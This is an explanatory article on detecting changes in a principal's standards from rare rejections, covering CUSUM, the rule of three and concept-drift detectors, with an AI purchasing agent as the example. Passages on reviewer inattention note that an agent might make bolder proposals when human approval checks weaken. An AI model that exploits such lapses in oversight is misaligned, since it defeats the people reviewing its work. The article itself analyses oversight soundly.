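# Detecting changes in a principal's preferences from rare rejections

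## What does it mean to detect a changed preference from rejections?

People often supervise work by refusing a small part of it. A manager sends back a purchase order, a ministry returns an agency's draft rule, or a programmer declines an AI agent's request to run a command. The *principal* is the person or body that may refuse the work, and the *proposer* is the AI system, team or agency that submits it. A *rejection* is any refusal, such as a veto, a denial or a declined permission prompt. After some months, the proposer usually has a fair idea of what the principal will accept, and rejections become rare. If the principal's standards then change without an announcement, the few remaining rejections may be the only evidence. Someone has to decide whether three rejections in one week, or none in two months, mean that the standards have changed.

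Statisticians have worked on the general problem of detecting changes since the 1920s, when it arose in factory quality control (Wang and Xie, 2022, *Sequential change-point detection*). *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the problem in terms of three things: a random process, a moment when its statistical properties change, and a decision maker who watches the process and tries to detect the change. With rejections, the process is the stream of verdicts. The decision maker is whoever reads the record, often the proposer, and can't observe the principal's preferences directly.

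### A purchasing agent and its manager

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. It drafts orders, and a manager approves or rejects each one before any money is spent. *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, by the consultancy BCG, lists a similar arrangement among three ways companies run such agents, in which the agent does the work and people approve significant decisions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small real case, an office shop run by an AI model nicknamed Claudius, which had to check with a human before every purchase because it had no payment interface. Anthropic also gave Claudius a second AI as its manager. That manager denied over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and authorised about eight times as many, so it rejected roughly one in nine. The manager in our example rejects only about one order in a hundred.

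In a simple model, each order has a boldness score, which might combine its price, how unfamiliar the supplier is and how hard the order would be to cancel. The scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so most orders are routine. About one in six scores above 1, and about one in 44 scores above 2. The manager rejects every order above a fixed score, the *boundary*, and approves the rest. Real managers are less consistent, and real proposals differ in more than one respect, but this model is enough to show the problem.

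With the boundary at 2.326, the manager rejects 1% of the time. If the manager becomes stricter and the boundary drops to 2.054 (a *tightening*), the rejection rate doubles to 2%. If the manager becomes more permissive and the boundary rises to 2.576 (a *loosening*), the rate halves to 0.5%.

Both changes affect few orders. After the tightening, an order that scores 1.5 still passes and one that scores 2.8 still fails. Only the 1% of orders that score between 2.054 and 2.326 get a different verdict. The proposals between the old boundary and the new one form the *changed band*. For the loosening, the band runs from 2.326 to 2.576 and holds one order in 200. The closest idea in the machine-learning literature is the "influence zone" in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026), which is the region of possible inputs that a change affects. The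 paper pairs it with severity, the gap between the joint distributions of inputs and verdicts before and after the change. By that measure, even a doubling of the rejection rate is mild, since the old and new managers would give the same answer on 99% of orders.

### Three explanations for a falling rejection rate

A drop in rejections from 1% to 0.5% could have at least three causes. The most obvious is that the manager now accepts bolder orders. The agent could instead have become slightly more cautious while the manager stayed the same. If the average boldness of the agent's orders falls from 0 to −0.25, only 0.5% of them cross the manager's unchanged boundary. It is also possible that neither one's preferences have changed, but the manager, tired or busy, now notices only half of the orders beyond the boundary. The share noticed is called the *catch rate*.

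| What changed | Boundary | Average boldness | Catch rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.326 | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| Looser principal | 2.576 | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| More cautious proposer | 2.326 | −0.25 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Less attentive reviewer | 2.326 | 0 | 50% | 0.5% |

In a record of only approvals and rejections, the last three rows look the same, with one rejection in 200 at random intervals, and a longer record does not help. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland, 2022), a paper about estimating the flow from oil wells, illustrates the problem in its simplest form. Suppose an output y depends on an input x through a straight line. An analyst who sees only y cannot tell whether the average of x rose from 0 to 3 or x stayed the same and the line rose by 3. The analyst also needs to see x,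 which for the purchasing agent means how bold its submissions were.

Machine-learning researchers call changes of this sort concept drift and distinguish two kinds. *Real drift* is a change in the verdict on a given proposal, while *virtual drift* is a change in the mix of proposals with the verdicts staying the same. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of someone reading news, where real drift is a change in the reader's interests and virtual drift is a change in the supply of articles. Both can occur together. Wang, Minku and Yao (2017) give the example of spam filtering in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*. Spammers keep disguising their messages, while users may start to label as spam a kind of email they used to accept.

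Virtual drift can also raise the rejection rate and be mistaken for a stricter preference. Cossu and colleagues describe a "zoom-in" form, in which many new inputs fall in a region that earlier data covered only thinly, revealing that the model had learned the boundary there poorly. An agent that starts submitting orders close to the manager's limit will get more rejections. It may conclude that the manager has become stricter, when the limit hasn't changed and the agent is only learning where it is.

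The less attentive reviewer now gives the same order a different verdict, which counts as real drift by the usual definition. But the manager's preferences have not changed, and the manager would still want the order stopped if asked. Real drift is therefore weaker evidence of a changed preference than its name suggests.

All three explanations have some support in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which concerns a coding agent that asks its users for permission to run commands. Users rejected 3% of these prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. That looks like a loosening of preferences, though users may also be tired of the prompts. Each rule also removes commands from the stream that users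 review, which is virtual drift. When an automated reviewer blocks a command, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed, so its next proposal is more cautious. The attention explanation has support from a study that slipped a dangerous command in front of paid testers, who blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

There too, the mix of proposals can change the overall rejection rate even when users' preferences stay the same. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. If plans made up a tenth of submissions, the overall rejection rate would be 6.6%. If their share fell to a twentieth, the rate would fall to 4.8%.

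Mistaking one explanation for another can do harm, because they call for different responses. A more permissive principal would welcome bolder proposals. A proposer that has become more cautious has learned nothing new about the principal's limit and may be withholding work the principal would approve. If the reviewer has stopped paying attention, bolder proposals are the worst response because bad ones are less likely to be caught, but an agent that treats every fall in rejections as permission will make them.

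### Detection delay and false alarms

Even if we set aside the rival explanations and assume that only the boundary can move, someone has to choose how much evidence is enough to declare a change. Most methods compute a running statistic from the verdicts and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. CUSUM, the best known, keeps a running sum of evidence for a change and resets it to zero whenever it turns negative. Lowering the threshold catches real changes sooner but also causes more false alarms from chance clusters of rejections.

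Two averages describe the trade-off between detecting changes quickly and avoiding false alarms. *Detection delay* is the average number of proposals between a change and the alarm. *False-alarm spacing*, which statisticians call average run length, is the average number of proposals between alarms when nothing has changed. Statisticians usually set a minimum spacing and then look for the method with the shortest delay.

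It is easy to set the spacing between false alarms too low by thinking in the wrong units. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the theory to language models that begin to make things up partway through a text, and counts in tokens, the word fragments that such models produce. A typical text in the data has about 120 tokens, so a spacing of 100 tokens is too short, because each fault-free text gives the detector about 120 chances to misfire. To limit false alarms to one fault-free text in a hundred, the rate has to fall to about one in 10,000 tokens. Likewise, if a purchasing agent files 120 orders a week and the manager accepts one baseless inquiry in a hundred weeks, the spacing must be 12,000 orders.

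*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed level, the detector has to become more conservative as time passes, and its expected delay increases at least with the logarithm of the time at which the change happens. This holds even when the distribution of the data is known exactly both before and after the change. A change in a principal's standards after five years would therefore take longer to detect than one after five weeks. Controlling the average time between false alarms avoids this penalty, but it means accepting that some alarms will be false.

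Delay also depends on how the preference changes. If the boundary drops from 2.326 to 2.054 overnight, the next 500 orders produce about five more rejections. If it slides down evenly over 1,000 orders, the first 500 produce about one more, which is too few to notice. Wang, Minku and Yao observe that most detectors handle abrupt drift well, while a slow change can delay or hide signs of the change. Cossu and colleagues distinguish two slow forms. In gradual drift, old and new standards overlap for a time, and in incremental drift, the standard moves through intermediate stages. A manager who applies the new standard only on some days would be an example of gradual drift. They also list recurring drift, where an earlier standard returns, as might happen with a spending freeze at the end of every quarter.

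### How much evidence one verdict carries

The shortest possible detection delay depends on how different the data look before and after the change. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures this difference as the average evidence that one observation gives for the true distribution over a rival one.

*Bayes' rule & KL divergence*, an online tutorial, explains it with a detective and a coin. The coin is either fair or biased, and the biased one lands heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Heads is twice as likely from the fair coin, so each head doubles the odds in favour of "fair"; a doubling of the odds is one *bit* of evidence. Tails is one and a half times as likely from the biased coin, which gives about 0.58 bits the other way. Now suppose that the coin really is biased. A quarter of the flips mislead the detective by one bit and three quarters help her by 0.58, so on average she gains

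$$0.75 \times 0.585 - 0.25 \times 1 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits per flip.}$$

About five flips yield one bit. If she began by thinking a fair coin twice as likely, five flips would bring her on average to even odds and five more to two to one for the biased coin. In general, if the true distribution gives outcome $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the rival gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

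The purchasing manager's verdict is also like a coin flip, but the coin is heavily biased. The manager rejects 2% of orders after tightening the boundary, compared with 1% under the old boundary. A rejection doubles the odds that the manager has tightened, which makes it as informative as the detective's heads, but it comes only once in 50 orders. Each of the other 49 approvals is very slightly more likely under the old boundary, so it lowers those odds a little. On average, an order provides 0.0056 bits of evidence, so one bit takes about 177 orders, compared with five flips for the detective.

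A classical result by Gary Lorden turns this quantity into a limit on speed. When the required false-alarm spacing γ is large, no detector can have a worst-case delay much below

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

with $D$ the divergence of the new distribution from the old, in natural units called nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Itkin explains it as a budget: a spacing of γ requires ln γ nats of evidence before the alarm, and each observation supplies $D$ on average. In the hallucination data each token supplied an estimated 3.5 nats, so with a spacing of 100 the floor is about 1.3 tokens. Actual detectors did far worse. The best took 11 to 13 tokens on the onsets they caught, and they missed more than two thirds of them. A verdict on a purchase order supplies 0.0039 nats, roughly a nine-hundredth of what one of those tokens does.

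A simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee gives some sense of how faint that signal is. They drew numbers from a standard normal distribution and, after 500 draws, raised its mean from 0 to 0.1. The change isn't visible in a plot of the series, and a well-designed statistic took about 500 further draws to reach its threshold. That shift provides 0.005 nats of information per observation, slightly more than a doubling of the manager's rejection rate does.

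### Few rejections, and only where the proposer still goes

The rarity of rejections is one of two things that set this problem apart from ordinary change detection. A run of 100 approvals is compatible with a boundary that has stayed the same, tightened or loosened. With the boundary at 2.326, 100 orders contain no rejection 37% of the time. The figure is 13% after the tightening and 61% after the loosening.

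The proposer also affects what evidence is available, because the principal judges only what the proposer submits. In the standard theory, the process keeps producing observations whatever the decision maker does, and in most work on data streams, the correct label arrives after every prediction. Here there is only *one-sided feedback*. If the agent decides against an order, the manager never sees it, and nobody learns whether it would have passed. Since the evidence about a moved boundary lies in the changed band, an agent that stops submitting orders there gets no more of that evidence. If it has learned to keep every order below a score of 2, it receives approval every time under all three boundaries, and no analysis of its record could show which one the manager now holds.

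## How long does it take to notice a change by counting rejections?

Suppose the purchasing agent has filed 100 orders and the manager has approved all of them. If the true rejection rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ approvals in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Rates that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to believe, so setting it equal to 5% gives an upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

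Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. For the purchasing agent, the 95% upper limit on the rejection rate is about 3% after 100 approvals with no rejections, and about 1% after 300.

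The rule gives an upper limit on the rejection rate, but what this implies about the boundary depends on what the agent submitted. If boldness scores still follow the standard normal distribution and the manager catches every submission over the boundary, a rate below 3% means the boundary is above 1.88. If the agent's average boldness has fallen to −0.25, the same 100 approvals only mean the boundary is above 1.63. The rule gives no lower limit on the rate, so it can't show how permissive the manager is.

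A run of approvals is also a poor way to detect that a manager has become less strict. Ruling out the old rejection rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 approvals in a row. A manager whose rate has dropped to 0.5% gives 299 straight approvals from any chosen starting point only 22% of the time.

### Scoring each verdict

Factories traditionally use the Shewhart chart, which counts defects in successive batches and raises an alarm when a count falls more than about three standard deviations from its average. With batches of 50 orders and a 1% rejection rate, the average count is half a rejection. The upper alarm line is between two and three rejections, and the lower one is below zero, so no batch could signal a loosening. A batch would need about 900 orders before zero rejections counted as unusual. Szarka and Woodall (2011), in *A Review and perspective on surveillance of Bernoulli processes*,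 conclude that standard charts of this kind are no longer useful when the event is very rare.

The Bernoulli CUSUM avoids batches by updating after every verdict. ("Bernoulli" refers to outcomes with two possible values, here approval and rejection.) The analyst picks the old rate $p_0$ and a new rate $p_1$ worth detecting, and gives each verdict a score. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, writes out the scores, which are logarithms of how much likelier the verdict is under the new rate:

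$$z = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} \text{ for a rejection}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \text{ for an approval}.$$

The running sum after order $t$ is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t),$$

and the alarm goes off when $S$ reaches a chosen height $h$. The reset at zero is there because nobody knows when the change began. As Wang and Xie show, this recursion gives the same result as working out the evidence for every possible starting date and keeping the largest total, and it needs no memory of past verdicts.

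In the sum for detecting a doubling of the rejection rate from 1% to 2%, each rejection adds 0.693 and each approval subtracts 0.0102, so one rejection outweighs 68 approvals. In the sum for detecting a halving to 0.5%, each approval adds 0.0050 and each rejection subtracts 0.693, which cancels the effect of about 138 approvals. Detecting both kinds of change requires running the two sums side by side.

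### The delay for a doubling and for a halving

Two approximations connect the alarm height to the false-alarm spacing and the detection delay:

$$\text{spacing} \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{D(\text{before},\text{after})}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{D(\text{after},\text{before})}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the true distribution written first. The formulas follow from an argument like the one Wang and Xie use for CUSUM. While the manager has not changed, each order on average leaves $e^S$ the same and lowers $S$ by $D(\text{before},\text{after})$, so $e^S - S - 1$ grows by $D(\text{before},\text{after})$ per order. This quantity starts at zero and is nearly flat there, so the resets barely affect it. Dividing its value at the alarm height by its growth per order gives the average time to an alarm. The same reasoning with $e^{-S}$ gives the delay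 after a change. Both formulas ignore how far the sum overshoots $h$ on the last step.

Suppose the company accepts one false alarm in 10,000 orders from each sum. At 120 orders a week, that is one every 83 weeks. Solving the spacing formula for $h$ and putting the answer into the delay formula gives these approximate results:

| | Doubling, 1% to 2% | Halving, 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| D(before, after), in nats | 0.00312 | 0.00194 |
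| D(after, before), in nats | 0.00391 | 0.00155 |
| Alarm height h | 3.58 | 3.16 |
| Approximate delay | 670 orders | 1,420 orders |
| Average rejections in that time | 13 | 7 |
| First-order formula, ln(spacing)/D | 2,350 orders | 5,950 orders |

The agent would notice the tightening after five or six weeks, when the manager has rejected about 13 orders instead of the seven expected at the old rate. It would notice the loosening after about twelve weeks, when the manager has rejected seven orders instead of the expected 14.

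An independent calculation in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* (Bourke, 2021) gives a result close to the first figure. Bourke computed delays for a CUSUM on the time between events and checked them by simulation. With false alarms 100 events apart, detecting a doubling took 12.6 events on average, or 630 orders at a new rate of 2%. The agreement is only rough, because Bourke recommends his tables for proportions up to about 0.5% and allows the sum to be partway to the alarm when the change happens.

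### Why the textbook formula is too pessimistic

The last row of the table uses Lorden's limit, which overstates the delay by a factor of about 3.5 for the doubling and 4.2 for the halving. The limit is correct as the spacing goes to infinity, but a spacing of 10,000 orders is far too short for it to be accurate when each order provides so little evidence.

The first-order formula in effect sets the alarm height $h$ to the logarithm of 10,000, or 9.21, which is too high. By the better approximation, a CUSUM with that height would raise a false alarm about once in 3.2 million orders, or once in five centuries at 120 orders a week. The company asked for false alarms to be only 10,000 orders apart. A height of 3.58 is enough for that, because each order moves the sum so little that it takes a long time to reach even a low height.

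10,000 orders contain only about 100 rejections, so there are few opportunities for a misleading cluster to occur by chance. The gap between the formulas closes slowly as the spacing grows. At a spacing of a million orders, the first-order formula gives a delay of 3,530 for the doubling, compared with about 1,800 from the better approximation.

### An average hides a wide spread

The delay before an alarm often differs widely from the average, so the average is a poor guide for a company's planning. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, designed a Bernoulli CUSUM for an expensive electronic part made for the American nuclear weapons programme. The expected failure rate was 0.5%. Crowder chose settings that would raise an alarm when four failures occurred within about 95 parts, and that gave a median of 8,000 parts before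 a false alarm. If the failure rate doubled to 1%, the median delay was 881 parts, but the alarm came within 172 parts in 5% of cases and took more than 3,500 in another 5%.

Crowder then ran the chart on past production records. It raised an alarm around part 1,800, where four of 61 consecutive parts had failed. The increase in failures was temporary, and the failure rate over the whole record was only 0.2%. A manager having a bad week could produce a similar cluster of rejections.

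The company will keep buying supplies after an alarm, so the agent can use the next verdicts to check whether the alarm was right. *On sequential detection of a shift in the probability* (1983) adapts CUSUM to processes like this one, which can't be stopped immediately, and takes account of observations that arrive after the alarm.

The calculation also treats verdicts as independent, but rejections can cluster. If the manager dislikes one supplier and the agent files five orders with that supplier, five rejections may express a single opinion. Bourke tested his charts on gaps between events that had more very short and very long values than independent events would produce, which is roughly the effect of clustering. With a moderate departure from independence, false alarms came every 44 events instead of every 100, and with a stronger one, every 20. The delay in detecting a real doubling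 hardly changed. An agent that ignores clustering will therefore overestimate how reliable its alarms are.

An agent can detect a change sooner if it knows when one is likely. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) describes a Bayesian approach that starts with a probability for each possible date of the change and raises an alarm once the updated probability that it has happened is high enough. Suppose the only plausible date is the start of the financial year, and the agent gives a 10% chance that the manager's rejection rate doubled then. Moving from 10% to even odds takes $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats, of evidence. If the rate did double, gathering that much evidence takes about 560 orders on average, which is more than a month's worth, even though the agent knows the date in advance.

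### Rarer rejections mean longer delays

If the company keeps the same number of rejections between false alarms, the delay grows roughly in proportion to one over the rejection rate. The approximations give the following delays for a doubling, with false alarms 100 rejections apart:

| Old rate | New rate | False-alarm spacing | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1,000 orders | 62 orders |
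| 1% | 2% | 10,000 orders | 670 orders |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 100,000 orders | 6,700 orders |

In each case detection takes about 12 or 13 rejections. When rejections are rare, approvals are nearly certain, so detection depends almost entirely on how many rejections have arrived and how long they took. Bourke's tables rely on the same property. He sets the old event rate to one and reports every delay as a number of events, which a user divides by the new event rate to get the delay in time.

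As an agent gets better at predicting its manager, it takes longer to notice when the manager's preferences change. When rejections fall from one in ten to one in a hundred, the agent is more useful, but detecting a doubling of the rejection rate takes more than five weeks instead of half a week.

The size of the change matters just as much. In Bourke's tables, with false alarms 100 events apart, a rise by half takes 21.1 events to detect, a tripling 7.9 and a tenfold rise 4.0. From a starting rate of 1%, that is about 1,400, 260 and 40 orders. A manager who suddenly starts rejecting one order in ten will be obvious within days, but moderate changes are harder to detect. Making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay: with 1,000 events between them instead of 100, detecting a doubling takes 23.0 events instead of 12.6.

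### Watching the gaps between rejections

When events are rare, people often find it more natural to record the time between them. Woodall (2006) notes that charts of the time between failures are much more common in health care than in industry. For the purchasing agent, this time is the number of orders from one rejection to the next, which averages 100 under the old boundary.

The simplest such chart checks each gap separately and, to detect a tightening, raises an alarm when a gap is too short. For false alarms to be about 10,000 orders apart, the only possible rule is to raise an alarm when the manager rejects two orders in a row. If the rejection rate doubles to 2%, this rule takes an average of 2,550 orders to raise an alarm, nearly four times as long as the CUSUM.

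To detect a loosening with the same spacing between false alarms, the chart raises an alarm after 460 straight approvals. If a manager has loosened to rejecting 0.5% of orders, this takes about 1,800 orders on average, compared with 1,420 for the CUSUM.

The gap rule is slower because it restarts its count after every rejection, discarding the evidence from earlier gaps. Suppose the manager approves 300 orders, rejects one, approves 350, rejects one, and then approves 280. Gaps like these would be unusual at a rejection rate of 1%, but none reaches 460, so the gap chart doesn't signal a change. In the CUSUM, each rejection cancels only 138 approvals, so the sum is equivalent to 162 approvals after the first rejection and 374 after the second. It passes the alarm height, equivalent to about 628 approvals, shortly before the last of the 280.

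Updating the chart only when a rejection arrives delays detection further. *Detecting a downward shift in a proportion using a geometric CUSUM chart* (Bourke, 2019) compares two ways of running a CUSUM on the gaps between rejections. One checks for an alarm only when a rejection closes the gap, while the other checks after every item, so an approval can set off the alarm. In its simulations, waiting for the rejection adds about $1/p$ items to the delay, or about 200 orders at a rejection rate of 0.5%.

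Comparisons on other data also favour methods that accumulate evidence. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, set four types of chart to the same rate of false signals and counted how many patients would be treated before each detected a change. CUSUM was the quickest for increases of less than ten percentage points. It also beat the g-chart, which plots gaps between events and was designed to detect decreases in low rates. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a sharper contrast, using escalators' running times between faults and their repair times. A chart that judged each observation separately missed a lasting change even when set to allow a false alarm every 50 observations. An adaptive CUSUM, which updates its estimate of the new distribution as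 data arrive, would have signalled the change by the 16th observation even when set to allow a false alarm only about every 3,000.

Specialists in rare events give advice consistent with this. Szarka and Woodall recommend CUSUM charts over charts that count the acceptable items between defects, even when the counting charts have added rules that look for patterns across several counts. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) similarly proposed the Bernoulli CUSUM for rare health events such as congenital malformations, after comparing it with a family of older methods.

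### Estimating the old rejection rate from a few rejections

All the delays above assume that the agent knows the old rejection rate is 1%. In practice, it has to estimate that rate from the same sparse record. If the manager rejected ten of the first 1,000 orders, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. The old rate could plausibly be about half the estimate or nearly twice it, so the agent's uncertainty is about as large as the twofold change it hopes to detect.

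Even an error well inside that interval can make false alarms much more frequent or detection much slower. Suppose the agent sets up its CUSUM to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, but the manager's baseline rate is actually 1.3%. By the same kind of approximation, false alarms then occur about every 2,800 orders instead of the intended 10,000. If the baseline is actually 0.7%, false alarms become very rare, but a doubling to 1.4% takes about 2,000 orders to detect. A CUSUM set up with the correct baseline and the intended 10,000 orders between false alarms would detect it in about 840.

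Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013) found in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* that a poor estimate of the event rate harms the Bernoulli CUSUM more than it harms a chart based on single gaps between events. They also found that estimating a low rate accurately may require a very large, often unrealistic, sample. This weakens the case for CUSUM in the early months of a working relationship, when the agent has hardly any rejections from which to estimate the rate.

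The worst case is a starting record with no rejections. The obvious estimate of the old rate is then zero, and the CUSUM fails because a single rejection would count as infinite evidence of a change. Lee and colleagues recommend a Bayes estimate, which combines the record with what people already know about the process.

When the record contains no rejections, the estimated rejection rate depends heavily on the choice of prior. After 300 approvals and no rejections, a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives an average estimate of 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for representing no prior knowledge, gives 0.17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such disagreements and argues for priors that express real information, such as how often similar managers reject similar orders. It also warns against using the 95% upper limit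 as a cautious estimate. If an agent took the rule of three's 1% as its baseline when the manager's true rate was 0.3%, the rate would have to more than triple before anything looked unusual.

### A test that does not need the old rate

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a method that doesn't require choosing a baseline rejection rate. After each verdict, the method splits the record at every possible point and uses Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples, to check whether the later part contains surprisingly many rejections given the total number. The result doesn't depend on the true rejection rate, because the test treats the total as fixed and uses only how the rejections fall between the two parts.

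Suppose the manager rejected ten of the first 1,000 orders and five of the next 250, so the rate doubled from 1% to 2%. If nothing had changed, the last fifth of the record would still contain at least five of the 15 rejections about 16% of the time. The doubling is therefore weak evidence of a change, even if the split was chosen in advance. The sequential method tries every split and keeps the most striking one, so it needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. Ross and colleagues found suitable thresholds by simulating a million records with no change in them.

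They then compared the method with a CUSUM given the exact rates before and after the change, aiming for 500 observations between false alarms. The table shows average delays for a rise from 10% to 20%. The misinformed CUSUM, which they tried only with the early change, was set for a rise from 20% to 30%.

| Method | Change after 300 observations | Change after 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with the correct rates | 44 | 44 |
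| Sequential Fisher test | 56 | 163 |
| CUSUM with both rates set too high | not tested | 497 |

With a long enough history, the Fisher test detects a change almost as quickly as a CUSUM set to the correct rates, though it isn't given those rates. When the history is short, it takes almost four times as long as that CUSUM but is still three times as fast as one set to the wrong rates. The wrongly set CUSUM is slow because it treats 20% as the normal rejection rate, so when the true rate rises to 20%, its delay is close to the usual gap between its false alarms.

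The simulations measured delays only for starting rates of 10% and above, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a manager who rejects 1%. At 10%, a history of 300 observations contains about 30 rejections. The purchasing agent would need 3,000 orders, or 25 weeks of work, to collect as many, and 500 orders to collect the five rejections in the short history. The test also becomes too cautious at low rates. Ross and colleagues found that a version meant to give a false alarm every 500 observations gave one about every 1,000 on average when the true rate was 1%.

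Still, the comparison suggests that the Fisher method is better for an agent with only a handful of past rejections, because a wrong baseline would do more harm than an inefficient test, and that a CUSUM becomes worthwhile once the agent has a few dozen rejections under a stable boundary. Drift detectors from machine learning also learn the old rate as they go, but they have other problems when one verdict is rare.

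No detection method works well when the record is too short. Butt studied Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace where traders rate each other, and asked how well any detector could identify dishonest traders from their ratings alone. Half of the traders had two ratings or fewer. Even a detector that knew the exact rating patterns of honest and dishonest traders could score only 0.45 against a strategic cheat, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false accusations. For traders with about two ratings, Butt's CUSUM achieved 95% of the best possible score, so a better method could have improved the result only slightly.

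Lee and colleagues recommend looking for a continuous measurement to monitor when the event is rare and estimating its rate would take an impractically large sample. For the purchasing agent, an obvious candidate is each order's boldness score, which the approval count doesn't include.

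## How do concept-drift detectors perform when one verdict is rare?

An agent that records each order's boldness score, price and supplier can train a *classifier*, a model that predicts whether the manager will approve the order. After every verdict, the agent can check whether the prediction was right. If the model starts making more mistakes, the manager's standards may have changed. Many *drift detectors* use this idea, but researchers designed most of them for streams in which both verdicts are common.

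### Detectors that watch the error rate

One of the earliest and most popular is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, give its rule. After $i$ predictions, the model has an error rate $p_i$ with standard deviation

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

If the manager's standards are stable, a learning model should make fewer errors as it sees more verdicts, so $p_i + s_i$ should fall. DDM stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from when this sum was lowest. It issues a warning when the sum reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and declares a drift at $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.

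Suppose the agent's model predicts approval for every order, so it is wrong 1% of the time. After 1,000 orders, $s_{\min}$ is about 0.0031 and the drift level is 0.0194. If the manager's rejection rate then doubles, the sum takes about 2,700 more orders to reach that level, ignoring chance variation. The Bernoulli CUSUM needed about 670, with false alarms 10,000 orders apart. DDM is slow because it averages over the whole record, so the 1,000 orders from before the change dilute the new error rate. If the manager instead rejected fewer orders, this model would make fewer errors, and DDM would store a new minimum without signaling drift.

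Like CUSUM, DDM fails when the record starts with no rejections, because it then treats the first rejection as a drift. Some later versions avoid this by waiting for a minimum number of errors. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams*, tried minimums between 10 and 70 for one such version. With one error per hundred orders, reaching those minimums takes 1,000 to 7,000 orders, and 7,000 orders is more than a year of purchasing.

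The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) tracks the number of predictions between one error and the next, and signals drift when errors come closer together. It was designed to catch gradual changes that DDM missed, though Korycki and Krawczyk note that it is less sensitive to sudden ones. If a model always predicts approval, every error is a rejection, so EDDM tracks the gaps between rejections.

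ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and compares the averages of its older and newer parts. When the averages differ by more than a threshold, it signals a drift and shortens the window. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality holds for any values between 0 and 1, so the threshold is very conservative for data that hardly vary. Applied directly, the inequality requires about 37,000 orders in each part of the window to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% rate with 95% confidence. The agent would take almost six years to file that many. An ordinary comparison of two proportions, which allows for how little such data vary, requires about 1,100.

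### Why accuracy barely moves

Suppose that a manager rejects 100 of 10,000 orders. The agent's model correctly predicts 80 of these rejections and wrongly predicts rejection for 20 orders that the manager approves. It has made 40 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.6%. The manager's standards then change so much that the model misses all 100 rejections, while still making 20 mistakes on approved orders. Its accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points, to 98.8%, even though it no longer predicts any rejections correctly.

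The failure is clear in two other measures, *recall* and *precision*, which both fall from 80% to zero. Recall is the share of actual rejections that the model predicted, and precision is the share of its predicted rejections that were correct.

Wang and colleagues describe three detectors for data of this kind. DDM-OCI, a version of DDM for imbalanced data, signals a drift when recall on the rare class drops significantly. Linear Four Rates tracks recall and precision for both classes and signals a drift when any of the four leaves its expected range. The third detector uses a test related to CUSUM to check for changes in *prequential AUC*, which measures how well the model ranks cases. For the purchasing agent, this is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen rejected order a higher risk score than a randomly chosen approved one.

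These detectors respond differently when a boundary moves. Suppose the agent's model has learned the old boundary of 2.326 perfectly and does not update. The table shows its performance after each change.

| | No change | Tightened to 2.054 | Loosened to 2.576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Recall on rejections | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Precision on rejections | 100% | 100% | 50% |
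| Recall on approvals | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Precision on approvals | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Ranking quality (AUC) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

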